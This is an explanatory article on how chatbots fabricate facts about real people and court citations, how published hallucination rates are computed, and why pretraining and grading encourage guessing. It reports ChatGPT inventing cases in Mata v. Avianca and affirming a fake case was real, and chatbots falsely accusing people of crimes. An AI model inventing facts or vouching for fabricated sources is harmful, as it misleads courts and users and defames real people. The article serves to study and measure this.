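# How Often Chatbots Invent Facts About Real People and Legal Documents

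## What counts as a hallucination about a person or a legal document?

In AI research, a hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model cites. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude hallucinate on many subjects, but their hallucinations about real people and legal documents have caused particular trouble. Chatbots have attributed false degrees, jobs and crimes to real people and given lawyers court decisions that don't exist. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings that contained fabricated citations.

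### How a chatbot arrives at a statement

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers in two stages. During pretraining, a training procedure adjusts them until the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next in an enormous collection of text. During post-training, developers use examples and feedback to make the model answer questions instead of merely continuing a passage. When a user asks something, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The model produces somebody's date of birth in the same way as a sentence about the weather, with no built-in step for looking anything up. As Cossio (2025) points out in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations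 in Large Language Models*, accuracy is not the direct goal of this process, and a true sentence comes out when the true words are also the probable ones.

A model answers from memory when it can use only what it learned in training, which researchers call "closed-book" answering. With retrieval, other software searches the web or a database and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. The AI summaries at the top of Google's search results work this way.

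*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference between answering from memory and using retrieval as one of view. Retrieval lets a model see the records that would settle the question, which it can't see when answering from memory. The model can still get the answer wrong if it misreads a page or incorrectly resolves a conflict between the page and its memory.

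### Hallucinations and other errors

Researchers have never fully agreed on what counts as a hallucination. According to Liu, Gangal and colleagues, the word first described machine translations unrelated to the original text. It later came to include summaries that added information not in the document, even when the additions were true, and it now often covers any fluent falsehood. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. That answer is true, but it is a hallucination if the standard is the passage. Anyone who counts hallucinations therefore has to say first what the claims will be checked against. For a person, that is normally the public record of their life, and for a court decision, it is the published text.

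An outdated answer is a different kind of error from a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo. This is wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it matches what the model learned. If a model instead describes the unusual collections of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, no text anywhere supports its answer.

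Bang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to errors copied from a source. If a newspaper wrongly reports a conviction and a model repeats it, the model has passed on a falsehood without inventing one. Reasoning mistakes are another separate kind of error. For example, a model might have the right accident date and two-year time limit but still miscalculate the deadline for suing.

Not everyone makes these distinctions. Cossio lists outdated facts and logical contradictions as types of hallucination, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes a model's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Separating these errors is useful because they need different fixes. Newer data fixes an outdated answer, and correcting an article may fix an answer copied from it, but neither helps with Storyhouse. However, the errors look alike in a finished answer, and a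 test that only compares answers with the truth will count them together. This is one reason published rates depend so heavily on what the testers counted.

### False statements about people

The simplest form is an invented detail. In May 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT placed it at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, DeepSeek at Harvard in 2005 and Llama at MIT in 2007, each with a different title. The titles were all plausible for a computer scientist, but they were wrong, and so were the years (it was 2001).

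The same process can produce false accusations of crime. Cossio mentions that ChatGPT accused a university professor of sexual misconduct, citing an article that did not exist, and said a mayor had gone to prison for bribery when the mayor had been the whistleblower.

Other falsehoods contain no invented facts, only accurate ones combined into a false statement. The law firm Quinn Emanuel treats this as a distinct pattern in *Defamation in the AI Era*. A well-known example is in *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*, a 2023 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. Microsoft's search engine Bing introduced Jeffery Battle, a veteran, businessman and adjunct professor, and then continued: "However, Battle was sentenced …". The prison sentence belonged to a different man, Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had tried to join the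 Taliban shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In a similar case in December 2025, a First Nation near Halifax cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because Google's AI summary had blended his biography with that of another man with the same surname, as The Globe and Mail reported in *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). MacIsaac alleged in a lawsuit, which he has since ended, that the summary described him as convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child online, according to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

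A chatbot can also identify the right person and the right document but overstate what the document says. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes Sergii Grybniak's suits against Google and X, which allege this kind of error. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused Grybniak of fraud and of selling unregistered crypto tokens. A federal court ruled against him on registration but left the fraud allegations undecided, and he settled without admitting them. Google's AI and X's chatbot Grok allegedly produced output stating that a federal court ruling had established fraud.

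### The parts of a case citation

In the US legal system, a lawyer who asserts a rule usually has to cite an earlier decision that supports it. The citation gives the exact location of the supporting passage in a compact notation, so the judge can find it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson discuss this example: *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993).

| Part | In the example | Meaning |
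|---|---|---|
| Case name | *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* | The parties or, as here, the subject of the proceeding |
| Reporter citation | 995 F.2d 348 | Volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, page 348 |
| Page reference ("pincite") | 352–53 | The pages with the passage the lawyer relies on |
| Court and year | 2d Cir. 1993 | The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, in 1993 |

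A citation often comes with a quotation from the decision and a statement of its holding, the legal rule or result that the decision stands for. Lawyers commonly put the holding in brackets after the citation, in a short phrase beginning with a word such as "holding" or "finding". Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, call these phrases explanatory parentheticals and note that judges, clerks and attorneys all rely on them.

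The grand jury citation is correctly formatted but false. 995 F.2d 348 is a real reporter citation, but it belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A reader who compares the case names will see the error immediately, but one who checks only that the volume and page exist will miss it.

### Five ways a citation can be wrong

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson sort the errors they found in court records into five kinds. A non-existent citation matches no real decision. For example, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" in a Nevada case in 2025. A mismatched citation joins the name of one decision to the reporter citation of another, as in the grand jury example. A lawyer in Pennsylvania also made this error, citing *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a number from the commercial legal database Westlaw that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a decision of a federal court in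 New York.

A database lookup exposes both kinds, and someone without legal training can enter the number and compare the name that comes back. An empty result doesn't prove that a citation is fake, at least in a free database. In Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's test material, 132 correct citations returned nothing on CourtListener, a large free collection of US opinions. A wrong number doesn't prove that AI was involved either, since their checking software also found more than ten citation errors that people had made in briefs filed before 2022.

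Looking up the citation does not expose the other three kinds, because the decision is real and the citation leads to it. One is an incorrect page reference, where the cited page does not contain the supporting passage. In the researchers' test material, "830 F.3d at 514" became "830 F.3d at 511". A checker needs a copy with the official page numbers to catch this error, and free copies sometimes lack them because the numbering comes from commercial publishers.

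A misquotation puts words the court never wrote in quotation marks. In a 2025 Colorado case, a plaintiff attributed a sentence about courts' power "to police themselves" to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision. The researchers report that the sentence is not in the decision. A text search of the full opinion is enough to reveal this. The change can be very small. One quotation in the test material replaces "carve-outs" with "exclusions" without changing the meaning.

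Misrepresentation means citing a real decision for something it does not say. One lawyer told a court that *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a Pennsylvania decision, required plaintiffs to show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement, but the decision does not address that question. Detecting this kind of error requires reading and understanding the opinion. Demir and Canbaz distinguish claims that a decision contradicts from claims that it never addresses. Changing "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" creates a contradiction, which a careful reader can point to in the text. To show that a court never discussed an argument, the reader must read the whole opinion.

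One citation can contain several of these errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson consider misrepresentation the most likely to distort the outcome of a case. This seems right, because an opponent can refute a citation to a non-existent decision in one line, but a false description of a real decision may persuade a busy judge. Yet their measure of how often ChatGPT models hallucinate citations counts only non-existent and mismatched ones, and they describe it as a lower bound.

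### Mata v. Avianca

Most of these errors appeared together in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), the case that made the problem widely known. Judge P. Kevin Castel recounted that Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca answered that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, who normally worked in state courts and had limited access to federal cases, asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. He then asked for supporting cases, and later for more, and Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up."

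Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023 without checking the cases. Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find most of them. When the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies, the two lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. At some point Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT about one of the decisions, typing "Is Varghese a real case", and it had replied that the case was real and available on Westlaw. Six of the decisions did not exist. On 22 June Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, through conscious avoidance and misleading statements to the court, and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm jointly. They also had to write to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. Castel dismissed Mata's suit as well, and the affair reached the front page of the *New York Times*, according to the legal news site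 Above the Law.

The fake *Varghese* opinion contains several kinds of citation error. It cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, a real Supreme Court case, under a *Federal Reporter* number that belongs to *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*. It cites *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* correctly but quotes language that does not appear in it, and it relies on *In re Rimstat*, a decision about attorney misconduct, for a point of bankruptcy law. Its citation to "Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp." falls between two of the five kinds, because Castel found no such decision but did find a real one, *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, at the same volume and page.

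The fake opinions also misstated facts about people. *Varghese* listed Patrick Higginbotham, a Fifth Circuit judge, as a member of an Eleventh Circuit panel. Another invented decision named "Alberto R. Gonzales", the name of a former US Attorney General, as one of the airline's lawyers.

### What people and court decisions have in common

Most people and court decisions appear in very few of the texts used to train a model, or in none. A few, such as presidents and landmark Supreme Court rulings, appear in a great many.

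Details about people and legal documents are also arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues contrast spelling, which a model can learn because it follows patterns, with birthdays, which follow none. Adam Kalai's research doesn't imply his birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Similarly, the facts of a dispute between a passenger and an airline don't determine the volume and page where the decision will appear. If a model neither learned such a detail nor has it in a retrieved document, it can't work it out by reasoning.

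The form, however, is easy to learn. Dissertations have a title, a university and a year, and federal appeals decisions have parties, a docket number and usually a panel of three judges. A model trained on thousands of examples can fill in every field for a person or case it has no information about. *Varghese* had all the fields of an appeals decision, including a real docket number that belonged to *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*.

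## How is a hallucination rate calculated, and why do published rates differ so much?

To calculate a hallucination rate, the tester counts the hallucinations in a set of answers and divides by the number of questions, claims, citations or other units in that set. The same set of answers can therefore correctly have a rate of 37% or 86%, depending on which unit the tester counts.

Mistaking what a hallucination rate is a percentage of can produce impossible totals. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* that one model had answered 54% of a test's questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%, which the company described as a share of total answers. Those figures add up to 142%, because the 88% was a share of only the questions the model had not answered correctly.

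### The four common denominators

The simplest way to calculate a hallucination rate is to divide the number of false answers by the total number of questions. If a model gives false answers to 20 of 100 questions, its rate is 20%. Questions the model declines to answer still count toward the total, so a model can lower its rate either by answering more questions correctly or by declining more often. Testers who ask for long answers often adapt this method by measuring the share of responses that contain at least one false statement.

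A biography can make dozens of statements, and marking the whole text true or false hides how much of it is wrong. Some testers therefore split each answer into individual claims and divide the number of false claims by the total. This usually gives a much lower figure than the share of responses with an error. If each claim in a 20-claim biography has a 2% chance of being false, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Real errors tend to cluster, because a model that has confused two people will get several details wrong at once, so the share of biographies with an error would be lower than this. A model can also lower its rate per claim by writing more. An invented conviction does the same damage in a short biography as in a long one, but it may be one false claim in five in the short one and one in fifty in the long one.

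In legal work, the natural unit to count is the citation. If a chatbot writes 20 memos with five citations each, and five of the 100 citations match no real decision, the rate is 5% of citations. But if those five are in different memos, 25% of the memos contain a non-existent citation. The rate also depends on which of the five kinds of citation error the tester counts.

The easiest denominator to misread is the number of questions that a model did not answer correctly, which includes wrong answers, partially correct answers and abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give the right one.

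### A worked example

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results, created AA-Omniscience to test factual knowledge. It launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law. The models answer from memory, with instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. In one sample question, the model must name the county that contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 decision of the Arkansas Supreme Court. The right answer is Faulkner County, so "Polk County" counts as incorrect.

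Each answer receives one of four grades. If *c* answers are correct, *p* are partially correct, *i* are incorrect and *a* are abstentions, the three main figures are:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. It subtracts a point for a wrong answer and nothing for an abstention, whereas a test that reports only accuracy rewards guessing.

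Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on this test, 57% according to Artificial Analysis. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, a compilation of published scores, lists its hallucination rate as 86%. Out of 6,000 questions, 57% is 3,420 correct answers, which leaves 2,580 questions. On 86% of those, or about 2,220, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer. On the other 360 it abstained or was partially correct. The same results give three different rates:

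| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions not answered correctly | 2,220 / 2,580 | 86% |
| All questions | 2,220 / 6,000 | 37% |
| Answers that were fully right or wrong | 2,220 / 5,640 | 39% |

Every answer is a single short fact, so the 39% is also roughly the rate per atomic claim. The test doesn't ask for citations, so it has no rate per citation. GPT-5.5 was right more often than it was wrong, but someone who sees only the 86% might think it was wrong almost nine times in ten.

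CodingFleet's figures for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 show how one model can be more accurate than another and still have a higher hallucination rate. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate (of questions not answered correctly) | Wrong (of all questions) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
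| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 47% | 36% | 19% | about 28 |

GPT-5.5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but when it didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Gemini did this only half the time. Opus 4.7 had the fewest correct answers of the three and also made the fewest errors.

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model is reliable. In Jackson and colleagues' 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates, 26%, but it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly and only 16% correctly. Artificial Analysis later recorded a rate of just 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

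### The newest scores

When the test began, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. In the last results on the original questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and corrected questions that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new set even though the models haven't changed, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

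Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference between those figures is the share of questions it got wrong, about 12%. Its hallucination rate is more than half because the rate covers only the questions it did not answer correctly, about 21% of the total, and it gave wrong answers to most of those.

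Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, a third of Fable's figure. But its net score is no higher than 64, so it answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Fable would be better for someone who checks every answer and wants as many correct ones as possible, and Gemini 4 Carbon for someone who can't check and would rather have no answer than a false one.

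Newer models don't always abstain more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the original questions. Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of all questions correctly and about 2.4% partially correctly, and abstained on 6.6%. Its hallucination rate was 72.6%, which works out to wrong answers on 23.8% of all questions. Fable 5 answered 65.4% correctly, and its hallucination rate of 63.6% works out to wrong answers on 22.0%. The newer model's shares of correct and wrong answers were therefore both 1.8 percentage points higher, and its net score was the same.

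Whether that is progress depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score weights right and wrong answers equally, so a guess improves the expected score whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a false citation does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, guessing is worthwhile only when the model has at least a 90% chance of being right. Under that weighting, Fable 5.1 is slightly worse than Fable 5.

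Claude Opus 5 shows a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that it scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, but that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The model answered more often when uncertain, and enough of the extra answers were right to raise its score.

Some of these scores include answers from more than one model. Anthropic's software can pass a question that raises a safety concern from Fable to another Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the ten tests in its overall index on Fable 5 in June, the software passed about 8% of the tasks to Opus 4.8. Most of these were scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

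### How the choice of prompts changes the rate

AA-Omniscience is deliberately hard. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write questions from authoritative sources, tested them on models from many companies, and filtered them by difficulty. GPT-5.5's 37% error rate therefore applies to obscure expert questions, and its rate on everyday questions would presumably be much lower. Results also differ by subject. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law and xAI's Grok 4 did best in health. Neither an overall score nor a law score shows how a model would do on questions about people, which OpenAI tests separately with PersonQA.

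OpenAI also chooses difficult prompts for its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers the August update of the models behind ChatGPT and includes results on three sets of prompts. The first set represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, the second is conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and the third is difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A model judge with web access checked the responses for errors, and OpenAI calculated both the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one.

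The larger of the two updated models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had factual error rates roughly 60% lower on all three sets than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. The smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, improved by more than 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI warns that the underlying rates don't reflect how often ChatGPT makes errors in ordinary use. The percentages are relative, so a 60% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%.

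Testing a new model on prompts that made earlier models fail can also make it look better than it is, because those prompts capture the old models' weaknesses but not any new ones. This bias probably doesn't explain most of Sol's improvement, because Sol improved about as much on the fact-heavy conversations, which OpenAI did not select for past failures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes no such comparison. Its hallucination section covers only conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI measured how often Astra's responses contained any factual error and how often they repeated the error the user had reported. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in normal use. It is unclear how much Astra improved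 on conversations that nobody flagged.

### How model judges work

Grading thousands of answers by hand for every new model would be slow and expensive, so testers usually use another language model to grade them. In AA-Omniscience, the grading model receives the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer, and returns a letter for one of the four grades.

The judge's instructions must cover many small questions. Jackson and colleagues tell it to accept misspelled names but to require an exact match for version and section numbers. If a model says it doesn't know who devised a philosophical thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the judge must count this as an abstention, even though Ginet is correct.

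Some of the original instructions are inconsistent. The judge should accept "100.2 million" as correct when a company's earnings are 100 million, but treat "28.1 million" as only partially correct when its profit is 28 million. One example even has the judge accept 1.75 metres as the height of a man who is 1.73 metres tall. These cases may be rare, but each one can change whether an answer counts as a hallucination.

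OpenAI's judge has a harder task because it grades open-ended conversations. It has to find the factual claims in a response, search for evidence and decide whether each claim is true. There may be hundreds of relevant web pages about a well-known event, but none about a private person, or only a page about someone with the same name.

A test of legal work that Artificial Analysis built with Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, divides the task differently. The models read case documents and write memos, deposition summaries and similar papers. One judge lists statements that may be false and quotes the evidence, and a second re-examines each item and upholds or dismisses it. This catches statements that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them. It does not check citations to case law or statutes, so a memo with an invented precedent could still pass.

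A model used as a judge may also give unduly high grades to answers from its own model family. To reduce this risk, Artificial Analysis has three models from different companies grade the overall quality of the legal work, then averages their grades. It looked for this bias and found little.

### How testers check a judge

Researchers usually check the judge by having people grade a sample of the same answers and comparing the two sets of grades. The simplest measure is the share of grades that match, but this is misleading when errors are rare. If 95% of claims are true, a judge that approves every claim will agree with a careful human grader 95% of the time without catching any errors.

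Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for agreement that occurs by chance. The formula is κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the actual share of matching grades and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A judge that approves everything gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as their judge because its grades were closer to human grades than those of three other models, but they did not publish an agreement figure. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the judge to GPT-5.6 Luna, citing strong agreement with human judgment.

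The company changed the judges on two other tests at the same time, and most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point. That index combines several tests, so the effect on AA-Omniscience alone could have been larger. Fable 5's net score was 40 in June and works out to 43 from the September figures. The new judge may explain some of that difference.

### What judge error does to a low rate

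A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag a true claim as false, or it can miss a false one. If *r* is the true hallucination rate per claim, *f* is the share of true claims that the judge wrongly flags, and *m* is the share of false claims that it misses, then:

measured rate = *r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*f*

Suppose that a judge wrongly flags 2% of true claims and misses 20% of false ones:

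| True rate per claim | Measured rate per claim | Share of flagged claims that are actually true |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33.2% | 4% |
| 4% | 5.1% | 38% |
| 2% | 3.6% | 55% |
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |

When a model's true hallucination rate is 40%, the judge's errors lower the measured rate somewhat, but nearly every claim it flags is false. When the true rate is 2%, more than half of the claims it flags are accurate. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. Improvements are also harder to see at low rates. A model that halves its true rate from 4% to 2% appears to improve by only about 30%.

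Judging errors can also make a model look too good. A judge that never flags a true claim but misses half of the false ones will report half the true hallucination rate. This is a particular risk when a chatbot misrepresents a real court decision, because a judge that checks only whether the case exists will approve the citation.

A tester who has estimated *f* and *m* from human grading can then estimate the true rate as *r* = (measured rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*). Checking only the flagged claims by hand takes less work and removes the false alarms. But to find errors the judge missed, people also have to check a sample of the claims it approved.

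### Questions to ask about a published rate

- What is the denominator? If it is the questions that the model did not answer correctly, multiply the rate by the share of such questions to get the share of all questions that it answered wrongly.
- Which errors count? A rate for legal citations may include only cases that don't exist, or it may also include real cases that don't support the claim.
- How did the tester choose the prompts? Results on past failures or very obscure facts don't show how often a model is wrong in ordinary use.
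- Which model gave the answers, on what date and at what setting? A model with web search may perform very differently from the same model answering from memory, and some products pass certain questions to another model.
- How often did the model abstain, and did its instructions encourage it to?
- Who or what graded the answers? For a rate of a few per cent, the judge's own error rate is as important as the result.
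- How large was the sample? If a tester checks 100 randomly chosen citations and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.
- If the claim is that hallucinations fell by some percentage, what was the rate before?

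## Why do models invent details about little-known people and cases?

Language models rarely get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong, but they often invent one for a person whose birthday appeared in a single obituary. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pretraining makes errors on rare facts almost unavoidable, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing. The paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026, is a revised version of a mathematical explanation that Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech published in September 2025.

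### Writing a true statement and judging one

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement, such as a person's name followed by a birthday, with classifying a finished statement as valid or as an error. Writing seems harder because a writer has to come up with a good candidate as well as reject the bad ones. They prove a version of this, showing that if a well-calibrated model often misjudges a certain kind of statement, it must also often write false ones.

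To connect the two tasks, they use the model's own probabilities as a judge. Imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. If there are |E| plausible errors in all, the judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. For any language model:

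error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that a statement the model writes is false.
- The misjudgement rate is the share of test statements that the judge wrongly accepts or rejects.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. For birthdays it is 1/364, or about 0.3%.
- δ measures poor calibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes statements from above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in real text.

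The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes any error the judge wrongly accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. True statements that the judge wrongly rejects also occur twice as often in real text as in the test. A calibrated model writes statements from below the cut-off about as often as they occur in real text. True statements can account for only a little of that probability, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so errors must account for the rest.

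A model that has learned nothing about birthdays might give all 365 dates the same probability for everyone. Every statement's probability then falls just below the cut-off, so the judge rejects them all. Half the statements are true, so the misjudgement rate is 50%, and δ is zero. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

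A model can avoid all errors, but only by being badly calibrated. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, nor does one that only repeats sentences from error-free training text. Their outputs don't match the mix of statements in real text, so δ is large and the inequality no longer guarantees errors.

Pretraining works against this kind of solution because it reduces a penalty that grows when the model gives real text a low probability. If the model wrote statements from above the cut-off too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty further. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the rate at which a small rescaling would reduce it, so δ should be small in a well-trained model. They also reproduce a 2023 comparison in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after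 reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

### Facts that appear only once

The number of errors to expect depends on how many facts are missing from the training text. Nobody can count those directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many there are from the number of facts that appear exactly once.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, with ten for each of 80 well-known people and one for each of 200 others. If someone removes a statement at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one that gave that person's birthday. A new statement from the same sources is much like the one removed, so the chance that it gives a birthday missing from the training text is also about 20%.

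The training text contains no information about the missing birthdays, so the model's training can't have depended on them. The proof can therefore treat these dates as if they were drawn at random after training. The judge then does no better than a coin toss on these people, whatever rule it uses. That adds 10 percentage points to the misjudgement rate, which the inequality doubles to 20%. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

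Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version that left out users' questions and "I don't know" answers. The newer theorem includes both and gives the corrections hidden in the word "about". With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday), and *N* is the number of training statements. With *s* at 20% and perfect calibration, the guarantee depends heavily on *N*:

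| Birthday statements in training | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | none |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

The figures at the top are low because a guarantee has to be more cautious when the sample is small, not because a model with less data makes fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues show that the bound can't be much higher, since a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen and picks a random date for everyone else has an error rate of roughly 20%.

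Like published hallucination rates, the 20% depends on what is counted. It is a share of statements, but 200 of the 280 people in the example, or 71%, appear only once. The predicted error rate also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them, so mostly about famous people. Someone who asks only about private individuals can expect a much higher rate.

Adding "I don't know" answers to the training text doesn't solve the problem. In the theorem's setting, a model learns from such text how often people decline to answer a given question, but not to decline when the fact is missing from its own training text. When it does answer a question about a person who isn't in that text, it still has to pick a date.

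The same reasoning applies to the docket number of a routine trial-court order, which may appear in only one or two documents. A citation also has far more possible wrong values than a birthday, so the 2/|E| correction is close to zero.

### Assumptions and objections

The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that users' questions follow the same mix as the training text. None of this is true in practice, but Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more errors where these assumptions fail.

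The theorem also assumes that every answer is random and unrelated to anything else, which could make the bound too high. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but a surname can hint at a nationality, and the court that decided a case limits which law reporters could contain it. With clues like these, a model can guess better than chance about some details it has never seen.

The older framework also uses an unusual definition of a fact. According to *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the mathematics of hallucination, the framework has no notion of truth beyond the source of the training text. If that source is Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct. The newer theorem lets the analyst decide which statements are errors, but it still assumes that the source contains none.

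Kalai and colleagues reject some researchers' conclusion that hallucinations are inevitable, because their own theorem covers only models that are still calibrated to their training text. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and say "I don't know" to all others. Post-training can make a chatbot behave more like that program by making it abstain more often than people do in the training text.

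Chatbots are notorious for inventing references, and this is the most difficult evidence for the theory to explain. Few references should appear only once, because researchers publicise their papers on websites, in CVs and in the reference lists of other papers. Kalai and colleagues, who raise the example themselves, point out that it doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum. They suggest the model itself could be the cause, since a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database does.

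"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also shows mathematically that an inadequate model makes errors whatever its training data. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can't tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind" or "his mind", because it uses only the words "out of". It gets at least half of these sentences wrong, however much text it is trained on. Modern models don't have this weakness, but the example shows that a model can get a fact wrong even when it is common in the training text.

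### Why guessing survives further training

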